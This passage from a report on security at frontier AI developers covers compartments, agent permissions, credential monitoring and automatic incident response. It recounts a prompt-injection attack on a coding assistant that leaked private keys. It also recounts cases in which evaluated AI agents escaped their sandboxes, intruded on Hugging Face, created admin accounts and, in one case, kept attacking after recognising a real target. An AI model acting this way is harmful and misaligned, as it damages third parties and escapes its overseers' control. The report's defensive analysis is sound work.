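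OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contains only part of its code and leaves out the model weights and the critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts can both be true, because a repository without weights or critical details can still show thousands of smaller techniques to everyone with access. Neither side has published anything that would let an outsider judge the value of those techniques.

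The sources also said that the repository's size and complexity may have discouraged some thieves. An AI agent can now search that much material quickly, so a developer with a large codebase can no longer count on its complexity to protect it.

### Why ideas are harder to confine than weights

The rules in the copying example work because weights are a file. A developer can store the file in one place, count the people who can open it and measure the data that leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that RAND's benchmark for the second security level requires weights to be stored exclusively on servers, which rules out every attack that depends on finding them on a laptop. They found no equivalent for research insights, because an insight exists in several forms and securing one leaves the others exposed.

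Attacks to steal insights can also be simpler than attacks to steal weights. Of the 44 ways to steal insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, six are not in RAND's earlier work on weights, including hiding recorders inside a building, reading over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee out in conversation. A microphone in a meeting room may be all a thief needs to steal an idea that a researcher can explain in half an hour, though it is almost useless for stealing a terabyte of numbers. As a historical example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945, with a listening device inside that went undiscovered until 1952.

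Limits on outgoing data lose most of their effect for the same reason. Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings in the Alfozan case. At 150 words a minute, a transcript would run to about 1.4 million words, or around 9 megabytes. Sending it under a limit of 1 megabyte per second would take about nine seconds.

A developer also can't use value to decide what to lock up, because some of the most important insights are also the smallest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of most large language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They therefore recommend compartments, each made up of the people, documents and systems that hold one body of knowledge, which is kept from everyone else. At their second level, staff informally limit what they share to the teams that need to know.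 The third level adds written lists of members and software that enforces them. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired learns about only one area of research. The fifth bars anyone from belonging to two of the top compartments.

Employees who leave still know what they learned inside a compartment, and they may not realise that some of it is secret. Screening at departure and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk that they disclose it, but the company cannot revoke their knowledge as it can revoke a permission.

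### Permissions for agents

AI agents can let employees see information outside their compartments if the agents have more access than their users. For example, a coding assistant can show an employee restricted code without a failed login or a permission violation, because the assistant is allowed to read the code and the employee is allowed to use the assistant.

The remedy is to give the agent its own permissions and, for each request, let it use only those that the person asking also has. A search then covers only the material that both the agent and the employee may read. If an assistant cannot apply this rule, each compartment needs a separate copy of the assistant with no access to anything outside that compartment. A model trained on the whole codebase may also reproduce restricted code in its suggestions, even if it can no longer open the files.

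Outsiders can also exploit broad permissions. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak on GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that the researchers used prompt injection, planting text that the model treated as instructions, to extract source code and cloud access keys from private repositories. The assistant could leak this data because it had permission to read it. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss even if the model still followed the planted instructions.

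Each agent should have its own identity, even if companies find it convenient to run agents under their users' accounts. When an agent shares a researcher's account, the logs show only her name, so investigators cannot easily tell her actions from the agent's. The company also has to lock her account to stop the agent if it misbehaves. If the agent has its own identity, the logs record its actions separately, and the security team can cut it off while she carries on working. Its credential should also cover only the current task and expire when the task ends. An agent that runs one experiment needs that experiment's code and data and the right to start jobs on one cluster, but not access to executives' calendars. Narrow permissions also limit the damage when an agent strays from its task without any attacker involved, as OpenAI's agents did during cybersecurity tests.

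Two-party authorisation no longer requires two people if one agent can request a copy of the weights and another can approve it. Two agents that run on the same model may share a fault, and the same planted text may mislead both, so a company that wants the protection of a second person has to require a human approver.

### What the limits cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two of their levels, which include role-based access and informal need-to-know sharing, to impose little burden. The third level includes formal compartments and temporary access rights, which begin to restrict how people work. The fourth and fifth would change the organisation by isolating facilities and limiting travel and remote work. Strict compartments hurt AI research more than most work because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. A researcher who cannot see another team's failed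 experiment may spend a month repeating it.

These drawbacks produce resistance inside companies. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some employees in the Reuters account got a similar impression from talks with OpenAI's management. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source told Reuters that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. That number, if correct, gives some idea of how much work it takes to tighten access after a company has grown using open systems. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity but thought creative design could keep the effect small.

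The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about whether the costly measures were worth the expense for a particular organisation. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive.

The staff time that an approval rule takes up depends heavily on which actions it covers. If 500 researchers each need one approval a day and each approval takes a colleague ten minutes, the company spends 83 hours a day on approvals. That is the full working time of about ten people, not counting the time researchers spend waiting. Colleagues who face that many requests will start to approve them unread. Requests to copy a frontier model's weights out of their store should be much rarer. A company that handles five of these a week has time for a second person to spend an hour on each.

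## Monitoring for stolen and leaked credentials

Access limits reduce what a thief can do with a stolen credential, and credential monitoring helps a developer discover the theft. Monitoring covers four practices: refusing passwords that appeared in earlier breaches, scanning the company's code and files for exposed keys, searching the data that criminals collect and sell, and looking for unusual use of credentials that still work. These practices differ widely in cost and reliability. A rule that required only "credential monitoring" would let a developer pick the cheapest, which is probably the password check.

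### Refusing known passwords

Passwords stolen from a website's user database often end up in large collections, which other criminals use to try to log in elsewhere. A company can compare each new password with these collections and reject any match. According to Have I Been Pwned, a free service that holds hundreds of millions of breached passwords, NIST's guidelines require this check whenever someone sets or changes a password.

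A company might hesitate to send its employees' passwords to an outside service, and with this one it doesn't have to. Hunt, in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, works through the lookup for the password "P@ssw0rd":

1. The company's software puts the password through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The function here, SHA-1, gives 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F): 21BD12DC183F740EE76F27B78EB39C8AD972A757.
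2. The software sends only the first five characters, 21BD1, to Have I Been Pwned. Five hexadecimal characters have 16^5 = 1,048,576 possible values, so they place the password in one of about a million groups.
3. Have I Been Pwned returns the other 35 characters of every hash in that group, with the number of times each password has turned up in breaches. In Hunt's example the list has 788 lines.
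4. The software looks for its own 35 characters in the list. It finds them next to the number 83,129 and refuses the password.

The service never receives the password or the full hash. If the password is on the list, the five characters narrow it to roughly 800 candidates, but that is of little use to someone who doesn't know whose password it is. *Enhancing Pwned Passwords Privacy with Padding* (Hunt, 2020) describes a smaller leak, in which an eavesdropper might work out the five characters from the length of the encrypted reply because each group has a slightly different size. The service can hide this by adding a random number of dummy lines. A company can also download the whole list and check passwords on its own computers, which seems the obvious choice for a frontier developer.

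A password that passes the check when an employee chooses it may leak a month later. A well-run company cannot simply look up its stored passwords to check them again, because it keeps them only in scrambled form, but it can repeat the check at each sign-in, when the employee types the password. It should also force a change after a match. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) cites a study by Thomas and colleagues in which only 26% of people changed their password after a browser extension warned them that it had leaked.

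The password check matters for leftover accounts that still accept a password, such as the test account through which Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft. It adds little protection for staff who sign in with hardware keys.

### Scanning code and files for keys

Programmers sometimes paste an API key into code for convenience, and every copy of that code then contains the key. Many providers give their keys a recognisable format. Live keys for the payment company Stripe, for example, begin with "sk_live". A scanner searches for such patterns and then checks whether each candidate key works by sending a harmless request, such as one that looks up which account an Amazon cloud key belongs to.

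Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys, using data from September 2025. They found around 2 million strings that looked like keys for 14 services, but only 1,748 (0.09%) were valid. Almost all the false matches came from one loose pattern for GitHub keys, 40 hexadecimal characters, which also fits many ordinary tracking codes. Matches were far more reliable for keys with a distinctive format. For example, 186 of the 219 candidates for the messaging service Telegram worked. A developer that issues its own keys can therefore make scanning easier by giving them a distinctive prefix.

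Of the valid keys, 181 were for OpenAI's services and would typically belong to OpenAI's customers. The 119 working GitHub keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private, and a single key gave access to 3,496.

Scanning source code alone would have missed 62% of the keys that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript, the language that runs in web browsers, because those keys appeared only in the finished files that build software assembles from the source. At an AI developer, a scanner should also cover chat messages, research notebooks and agent transcripts, since keys can end up there too.

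When a company finds a leaked key, it has to cancel the key to make it safe. The keys that Demir and colleagues studied stayed public for 12 months on average. Two weeks after the researchers warned the owners, the number of exposures had fallen by half, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. A requirement should therefore measure how quickly a company cancels a leaked key.

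Attackers also scan for leaked credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes two cases that Google's threat analysts published in September. In one, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a group of agents there. The agents searched for vulnerable systems, fixed their own technical problems and compromised thousands of other organisations' credentials, all in under six hours. In the other, Google found an exposed server running a framework called Recon, which sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time, including keys for cloud and AI services. A company that leaves a key on a public page for a day should assume someone has already tried it.

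### Searching what infostealers collect

An infostealer collects data from an infected computer into a file, called a log, and sends it to its operator, who may use, sell or share it. Monitoring firms collect these logs from criminal forums and markets. A company gives such a firm its email domain and the addresses of its sign-in pages, and the firm reports any log that contains them. The log can also show how the infection happened. *Tracking What Works* (2026) used 53,896 logs from one such firm, Flare, to identify what victims had been tricked into downloading.

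The best-known figure for the AI industry is IBM's count of about 300,000 stolen ChatGPT logins in 2025, which Hurley reports in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*. These logins belong to users, not OpenAI employees, and the figure is not evidence of a breach at OpenAI. An IBM manager told Hurley that the volume was consistent with the previous year. The total is about 0.04% of ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users. The loss can still be serious for the people affected, because an intruder can read their past conversations, including any company plans they pasted in.

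IBM could not produce similar counts for several other chatbots because their users sign in with a Google, Apple or Microsoft account, so the logs contain no separate chatbot password. A developer searching the logs for its own employees' credentials has the same problem. If employees reach dozens of internal tools through one central account, the developer has to search for that account and its session tokens, because the tools' names may never appear next to a password.

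Infostealers have also begun to collect the files that AI agents leave on programmers' machines. Early in 2026, a threat analyst at the security firm GuidePoint told Hurley that he had not seen any infostealers that specifically targeted language models. By September, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google was seeing operators also search for the configuration files of AI development tools. The security company Gen Digital found that these files can hold access tokens, other stored credentials and the history of a programmer's conversations with the agent, sometimes unencrypted. A thief who gets them can get into the programmer's account and learn which projects are worth examining.

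A search of criminal markets finds only the credentials offered there. An intelligence service that steals a researcher's login for its own use has no reason to sell it. Criminals don't always sell what they steal either. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, a group that plants credential stealers in open-source software, sometimes passes stolen credentials to partners who specialise in extortion. Sellers also exaggerate. In February 2025 one claimed to hold more than 20 million ChatGPT accounts, nearly 70 times IBM's count for that whole year.

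### Old passwords and the Snowflake breaches

The breaches at customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, show how long a stolen password can stay useful. From at least 14 April 2024, a criminal group signed in to customers' databases, copied the data and tried to extort the owners. Snowflake learned of this on 23 May, 39 days later. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed.

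TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) relays the investigators' finding that the group used valid passwords, most of which infostealers had taken from computers that Snowflake did not own, some as early as 2020. At least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had a known earlier exposure. The affected accounts did not require MFA or restrict sign-ins to trusted network addresses, and some customers had not changed their passwords for as long as four years.

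This is close to the most favorable case for searching infostealer logs, since many of the victims had months or years in which a search could have warned them. But the 79.7% is an upper estimate of the share of accounts a search would have protected. Investigators matched the accounts to earlier thefts afterwards, when they knew which ones to look up, and a monitoring firm might not have held every log at the time. The other accounts, up to a fifth, had no known exposure.

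Cheaper measures would also have worked in this case. A second factor would have made the four-year-old password useless by itself, as would changing the password at any point after the theft. Log searches are most useful at companies that have done neither, or that have missed some accounts. A developer that uses hardware keys everywhere gains more from finding recent session tokens and machine credentials. These may work for only hours or days, so the search has to be fast.

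### Spotting abnormal use

If nobody publishes or sells a stolen credential, the developer can detect the theft only from how the thief uses it. Detection software records each account's normal activity, such as its usual devices, locations, working hours and download volume. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from that pattern and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also flags more employees who are travelling or working late.

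Malicious sign-ins are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a developer's staff and software sign in 100,000 times a day, and an intruder makes one of those sign-ins every ten days. A detector that flags 95% of malicious sign-ins and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones would raise about 1,000 false alerts over those ten days.

- False alerts per day: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100
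- Genuine alerts per day: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095
- Share of alerts that are genuine: 0.095 ÷ 100.095 ≈ 0.095%

The security team would read about 1,000 false alerts in ten days to find a single real one. At ten minutes per alert, that would take almost 17 hours of work a day, and people who have just dismissed 500 false alerts are likely to dismiss the next alert even if it is real.

The developer can improve these odds by monitoring fewer sign-ins more closely. Suppose 200 of the daily sign-ins reach the systems that hold model weights, and any sign-in by the intruder is among them. The same detector then gives one false alert every five days, and about a third of all its alerts are genuine. A security team has time to investigate each alert properly.

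An exact match on a leaked key avoids this problem. Suppose the developer has 100,000 live keys, each made of 40 random hexadecimal characters, and compares them with a trillion strings from websites and criminal markets. The expected number of chance matches is 10^5 × 10^12 ÷ 16^40, or about 7 × 10^-32. Any match is a real leak unless the company published the key on purpose, so software can cancel the key without waiting for a person. In the scan by Demir and colleagues, only 0.09% of the initial hits were genuine, nearly the same share as in the sign-in example, but a request to the provider showed within moments whether each hit was genuine. No test for a suspicious sign-in is as conclusive, although asking the user to touch her hardware key again comes close.

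Attackers can also make their activity look ordinary. The agents in Google's six-hour case worked from inside the victim's cloud systems, so their traffic came from legitimate addresses. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes suspected North Korean hackers who created new GitHub keys inside their victims' systems and named them after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A developer can catch such keys by listing every machine credential with its owner and purpose, and treating any unlisted key as an intrusion.

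Even a correct alert may come too late. In 2022, intruders used a LastPass engineer's stolen credentials to enter the company's cloud storage. Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert, but according to *Breaking the Vault* (2025), the intruders had already copied customers' data and password vaults.

### Three weeks with a stolen key

METR, an organisation that tests what frontier models can do, has published an account of a theft that its monitoring missed. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a sign-in page. AI had written much of the application, and a flaw silently switched off the sign-in, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent's API key by asking the agent for it, and used the key for three weeks. METR (2026) values the model use at about $600,000, though the AI company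 that issued the key had given METR the credits for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff routinely run large evaluations and were used to strange error messages about usage limits. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. Nobody was paying for the usage, so no bill arrived. At the time, METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

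Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that someone ran up $82,314 in two days on the Google key of a three-developer startup in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. That is nearly 7,000 times the startup's usual daily rate, and even a simple spending alert could have caught it within minutes. METR's loss of about $29,000 a day was comparable to the startup's $41,000, but METR's normal use was so heavy that the theft did not stand out.

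A frontier developer is much more like METR than like the startup, because its researchers start enormous jobs without notice and a thief's workload could pass for one of them. A fixed budget for each key therefore helps more than a statistical model of normal use. If a key for a small experiment is capped at $500 a day, a thief can spend no more than that, however busy the rest of the company is. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. A developer can do more, because it issues the keys to its own models and can build in whatever limits it likes.

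Thefts of this kind have become a business. In cases that Mandiant handled in 2026, attackers ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day on a victim's account, and up to $1 million in total. They resell the access through underground shops for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. METR's stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. METR keeps its keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards behind stricter barriers, and it found no sign that the attacker had reached them.

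### Credentials that expire by themselves

With monitoring alone, a stolen credential works until someone notices. A developer can limit this period by using credentials that expire quickly. Instead of holding a permanent key, a program that needs to read a dataset requests access from an identity service. The service checks which machine and job the request comes from, then returns a token that opens only that dataset and expires after, for example, an hour. Programmers have no long-lasting key to paste into code, and an old token that a scanner later finds no longer works.

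Biometric Update reports that NIST recommends giving AI agents credentials on demand, each for one intended recipient and only for as long as the task requires, because permanent API keys don't prove who is presenting them. Someone who steals a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, whereas the keys that Demir and colleagues found had been publicly exposed for a year.

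A token that expires in half an hour can still give an intruder enough time to copy a terabyte of weights over a fast, uncapped link. Expiry also doesn't stop an intruder who stays on the machine, because they can keep requesting new tokens as the program does. METR's attacker had added their own login to the researcher's server and could have done this. Many systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens, and Gen Digital found infostealers collecting those too. The identity service becomes a prime target, since anyone who controls it can issue any token they want. Some outside services still accept only permanent keys.

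Short-lived credentials can replace much of the searching for leaked keys, but not monitoring for abnormal use. They expire before an old theft can do much harm, unlike the credentials used in the Snowflake breaches. A sensible rule would make short lifetimes the default and require monitoring for every credential that cannot expire quickly.

### What "continuous" can mean

The term "continuous monitoring" is vague enough that a company searching criminal markets once a week could claim to do it. A regulator could define it by setting a maximum delay between an event and an alert. The limits below are illustrative and do not come from any standard.

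| Practice | What starts the clock | Longest delay before an alert or refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password check | Someone sets a password or signs in with one | None: the check comes before the system accepts it |
| Key scanning | Someone saves code, publishes a build or shares a file | None for code and builds; one hour for chats and documents |
| Search of infostealer logs | A log reaches the monitoring firm | One hour |
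| Detection of abnormal use | Someone uses a credential | Five minutes for model weights; one hour elsewhere |

The clock for infostealer logs cannot start at the theft, because the developer doesn't know when it happened. The definition also needs a coverage figure, such as the share of live credentials that each practice includes, and a limit on the time from alert to cancellation. If a company searches once a day and gives its staff eight hours to act, a key that leaks just after a search can stay usable for 32 hours, more than five times as long as the whole campaign Google described. The developer can measure its real delay by planting a decoy key where the scanner should look and timing the alert.

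### Staff, home computers and contractors

An infostealer log from an employee's home computer contains much more than a work password. The logs in *Tracking What Works* included details of the machine, the browsing history and a list of files. An employer that buys the full log could learn about an employee's health, finances or job search, and about anyone else who uses that computer. To find a stolen work credential, the employer needs only the account name, the kind of credential and the date of the infection. The monitoring firm can search for the company's email addresses and pass on only those fields. An employer that also wants to check employees' private email addresses should ask for their consent. Each country's privacy and employment law determines how much of this an employer may do.

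Logs kept to detect abnormal use show when each researcher signs in and what she opens, so they can also be used to measure how hard she works or whom she talks to. Staff who expect this have a reason to move their work to private tools that the security team cannot see. A developer can reduce the risk by letting only the security team read the logs, deleting them after a fixed period and recording every search of them.

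The company needs the owner's agreement to install monitoring software on a computer it doesn't own. But it can refuse sign-ins from such computers, so that an infostealer on a home computer has no work password or session token to steal. This is stricter than many companies would like, but infostealers took many of the Snowflake passwords from personal computers, and METR's key was on a researcher's personal server. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside machines, and the rules cover contractors as well as employees.

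Credential monitoring can easily miss contractors. They often sign in with another company's email address, so a search for the developer's domain won't find their stolen passwords, and the developer doesn't own their laptops. The developer can issue each contractor one of its own accounts and laptops, or write the same monitoring and notification duties into the contract. Outside evaluators need particular care because some, such as METR, hold keys to unreleased models.

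## Automatic incident response

Automatic incident response covers the containment steps that software takes after a monitoring alert without waiting for a person, such as cancelling a credential, disconnecting a machine or stopping an agent.

A company can have automatic detection, a written response plan and incident reporting but still lack automatic incident response. Automatic detection only raises an alert, which may wait at night until someone wakes up. A written response plan assigns tasks, but people have to carry them out. Incident reporting informs an authority or an affected party within a set time, and it can start long after the attacker has left. Only automatic response can end a stolen session within seconds. A company could satisfy a rule that requires "an incident response capability" with the written plan alone.

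### The stages of a response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organisation should prepare for and handle incidents. It is the third revision of NIST's SP 800-61 and replaces a version from 2012, when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

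The guide defines an event as anything observable that involves computers, such as a sign-in. An incident endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or violates a law or the organisation's own security policies. An agent leaving its test environment therefore counts as an incident even when no outsider is involved.

Nelson and colleagues organise incident response under six functions: three for preparation (Govern, Identify and Protect) and three for the response itself (Detect, Respond and Recover). The table divides the response between software and people. Nelson and colleagues leave much of that division to each organisation, so the last column is partly a judgement about what suits a frontier developer.

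| Stage | Purpose | What software can do alone | What to leave to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Find suspicious events and decide whether they amount to an incident | Collect logs, link related events, raise alerts | Unclear cases |
| Respond: triage | Estimate severity and set priorities | Give a first ranking | The final order when staff are short |
| Respond: contain | Stop the incident from spreading | Take cheap, reversible steps | Shutting down a critical service |
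| Respond: eradicate | Remove what the intruder left behind | Delete known malware, disable breached accounts | Confirming that nothing remains |
| Respond: notify | Inform everyone affected | Alert the company's own responders | Notices to outsiders |
| Recover | Restore systems and check them | Restore clean copies, scan them | Declaring the incident over |

In its guide, NIST advises organisations only to consider automatic containment and eradication. It makes a stronger recommendation that they should let responders choose containment steps by hand, instead of or alongside the automatic ones. A law that required automatic response would therefore go further than NIST does.

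### Five containment steps

Whether a step is safe to automate depends on what a mistake costs and how easily someone can undo it.

Revoking a token is usually the safest step. If the alert was false, a researcher whose token was revoked loses about a minute signing in again with her hardware key. Tokens used by software need more care, because revoking the wrong one can take down a service that customers rely on. A developer can reduce that risk by having a replacement token ready.

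Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections while leaving it switched on. An employee whose laptop is isolated by mistake loses a few hours. Isolating one server in a training cluster can stall an entire training run unless a spare takes over, because a large run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Blocking outgoing traffic disrupts some systems more than others. If a test environment should have no internet access, software can block its connections without interrupting legitimate traffic. The same block on the systems that serve a public chatbot would cause an outage.

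Stopping an agent normally means losing only its unfinished task. But stopping an agent halfway through changing a database may leave the database in a broken state, so it is often better to freeze the agent and keep a copy of its work. The software also has to revoke the agent's credentials and end anything else the agent started.

Pausing a training run is the most expensive of the five responses. The developer loses the work done since the last saved copy of the model and pays for chips that stand idle. If the chips cost $100,000 an hour, a half-hour pause that also loses half an hour of work costs about $100,000, and a two-day halt costs about $5 million.

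### When software should act without a person

A simple rule compares the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the alert is genuine, L the loss the company avoids by not waiting for a person, and D the cost of a mistaken action. If the alert is genuine, acting at once saves L. The action itself adds no extra cost in that case, because a responder would have taken it anyway, only later. If the alert is false, acting costs D. Software should therefore act alone when

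p × L > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D ÷ (L + D).

The figures below are illustrative and assume that L is $2 million.

| Action | Cost if mistaken (D) | Act alone when p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the user to touch her key again | $1 | 0.00005% |
| Lock one account | $20,000 | 1% |
| Pause a training run for half an hour | $100,000 | 4.8% |
| Halt a training run for two days | $5 million | 71% |

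A developer needs a separate threshold for each of the four actions, because a single instruction to "respond automatically to serious alerts" cannot suit them all. If the company sets one threshold at 71%, thieves keep their sessions unless an alert is at least 71% likely to be genuine. If it sets the threshold at 1%, up to 99 of every 100 halted training runs could be mistakes. With separate thresholds, the same alert can trigger a less disruptive step while a person considers a more disruptive one. For example, if a third of the alerts on the weight store are genuine, software should lock the account and pause the run briefly, but leave the two-day halt to a person.

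L also depends on how long a person takes to respond. Suppose an intruder does $250,000 of damage an hour. Waiting costs $2 million if nobody looks at the alert for eight hours at night, but about $42,000 if someone responds in ten minutes during the day. The threshold for locking an account is therefore 1% at night and about 32% during the day, so a developer could reasonably let software do more at night. Damage from the theft of model weights does not build up evenly, though. A thief who can copy a terabyte of weights in 13 minutes will have all of them before an engineer who needs 20 minutes can respond.

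The rule depends on good estimates. L should include only the loss that the action would prevent, and revoking one token may prevent little if the thief holds ten. The loss from the theft of a frontier model is also hard to estimate. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low, because some of the harm falls on other people.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful test of automatic response because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published detailed timelines. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation with its usual misuse safeguards switched off, and the agents were trying to solve the evaluation's tasks. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

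| Stage | Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to the evaluation |
| Escape | 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the public internet |
| Intrusion | 11 July, 04:38, to 13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| Disclosure by the victim | 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
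| Discovery at OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| First containment of this activity | 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the evaluation |
| Attribution and notice | 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| Public statement | 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible |

Automatic response could most clearly have shortened the delay on 19 July, when the first runs were stopped five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account inside OpenAI's systems. Software could have frozen the evaluation within minutes if it could identify which evaluation the activity came from. OpenAI identified the evaluation only after the alert, which is another reason to give every agent its own identity.

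A faster response on 19 July would have protected OpenAI but not Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were on the internet until an alert eleven and a half days after their escape, and response software could not have acted without an alert. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

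The 27 June alert came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders investigated it and correctly linked it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Under the decision rule, this looks like a mistake. If halting an evaluation costs $50,000 and L is $2 million, the threshold is only 2.4%, and the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. They may have judged L to be close to zero because the agents seemed to be doing no harm outside the test.

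An automatic stop needs a condition for restarting. Stopping the evaluation in June might only have delayed the intrusion. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw it had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within about a day. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to fix the root causes of an incident before returning restored systems to use.

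OpenAI's monitoring software now reads the agents' written reasoning and pages staff about the most severe alerts at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which suits a low threshold for pausing. OpenAI is also building a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion, but this is its own assessment, made when it already knew the outcome.

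### The delays at Hugging Face and between the companies

Hugging Face, the victim, was also slow to respond. The last recorded action in the intrusion came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That was more than 57 hours after agents first got data out of the company's production systems. Several of its security tools had raised alerts, but nobody connected them or raised their severity in time, so software that acts only on severe alerts would also have missed the intrusion.

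Most of the attack happened over a weekend. The agents went from a single foothold to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). A security team that waits until Monday to respond cannot keep up with an attack this fast. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a severe alert, on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

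Identifying the source took another week. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI system. If the companies had automatically compared such traces, they might have made the connection by 16 July, but they would have needed an agreement to share them.

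The number of agents made containment harder. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through an improvised board, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping agents one at a time would have left hundreds running. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every job of a given type at once.

OpenAI also had to find everything the agents had left behind, and on 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the activity, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A stop command reaches only the systems the developer has listed, so the developer needs a complete list before an incident starts.

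### Breaches that surfaced only in an audit

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own past evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

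Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, whereas an internal research model stopped once it realised this.

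Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It halted all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest breach had gone undetected for 12 to 17 weeks, depending on when in April it happened, so automating detection could have saved months, far more than the hours saved by automating the halt. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

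Such monitoring would have to find about one bad run in 23,500. Suppose a detector catches all six bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise 141 false alarms, and only about 4% of its alerts would be genuine. If stopping a run by mistake costs $500, software should still stop every flagged run as long as stopping a bad one avoids an average loss of more than about $12,000 (141 ÷ 6 × $500). One of the three incidents exposed several hundred rows of an organisation's production data, which could easily cost more than that to investigate and repair.

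An even simpler check is to have software in the test environment try to connect to an outside address before each run. If the connection succeeds in an environment that should be offline, the run doesn't start. This check would produce almost no false alarms. It could have caught an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found a previously unknown flaw.

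In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, without any warning from Anthropic, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. A person who joined the response the next morning could not have prevented those downloads.

### False alarms and deliberate lockouts

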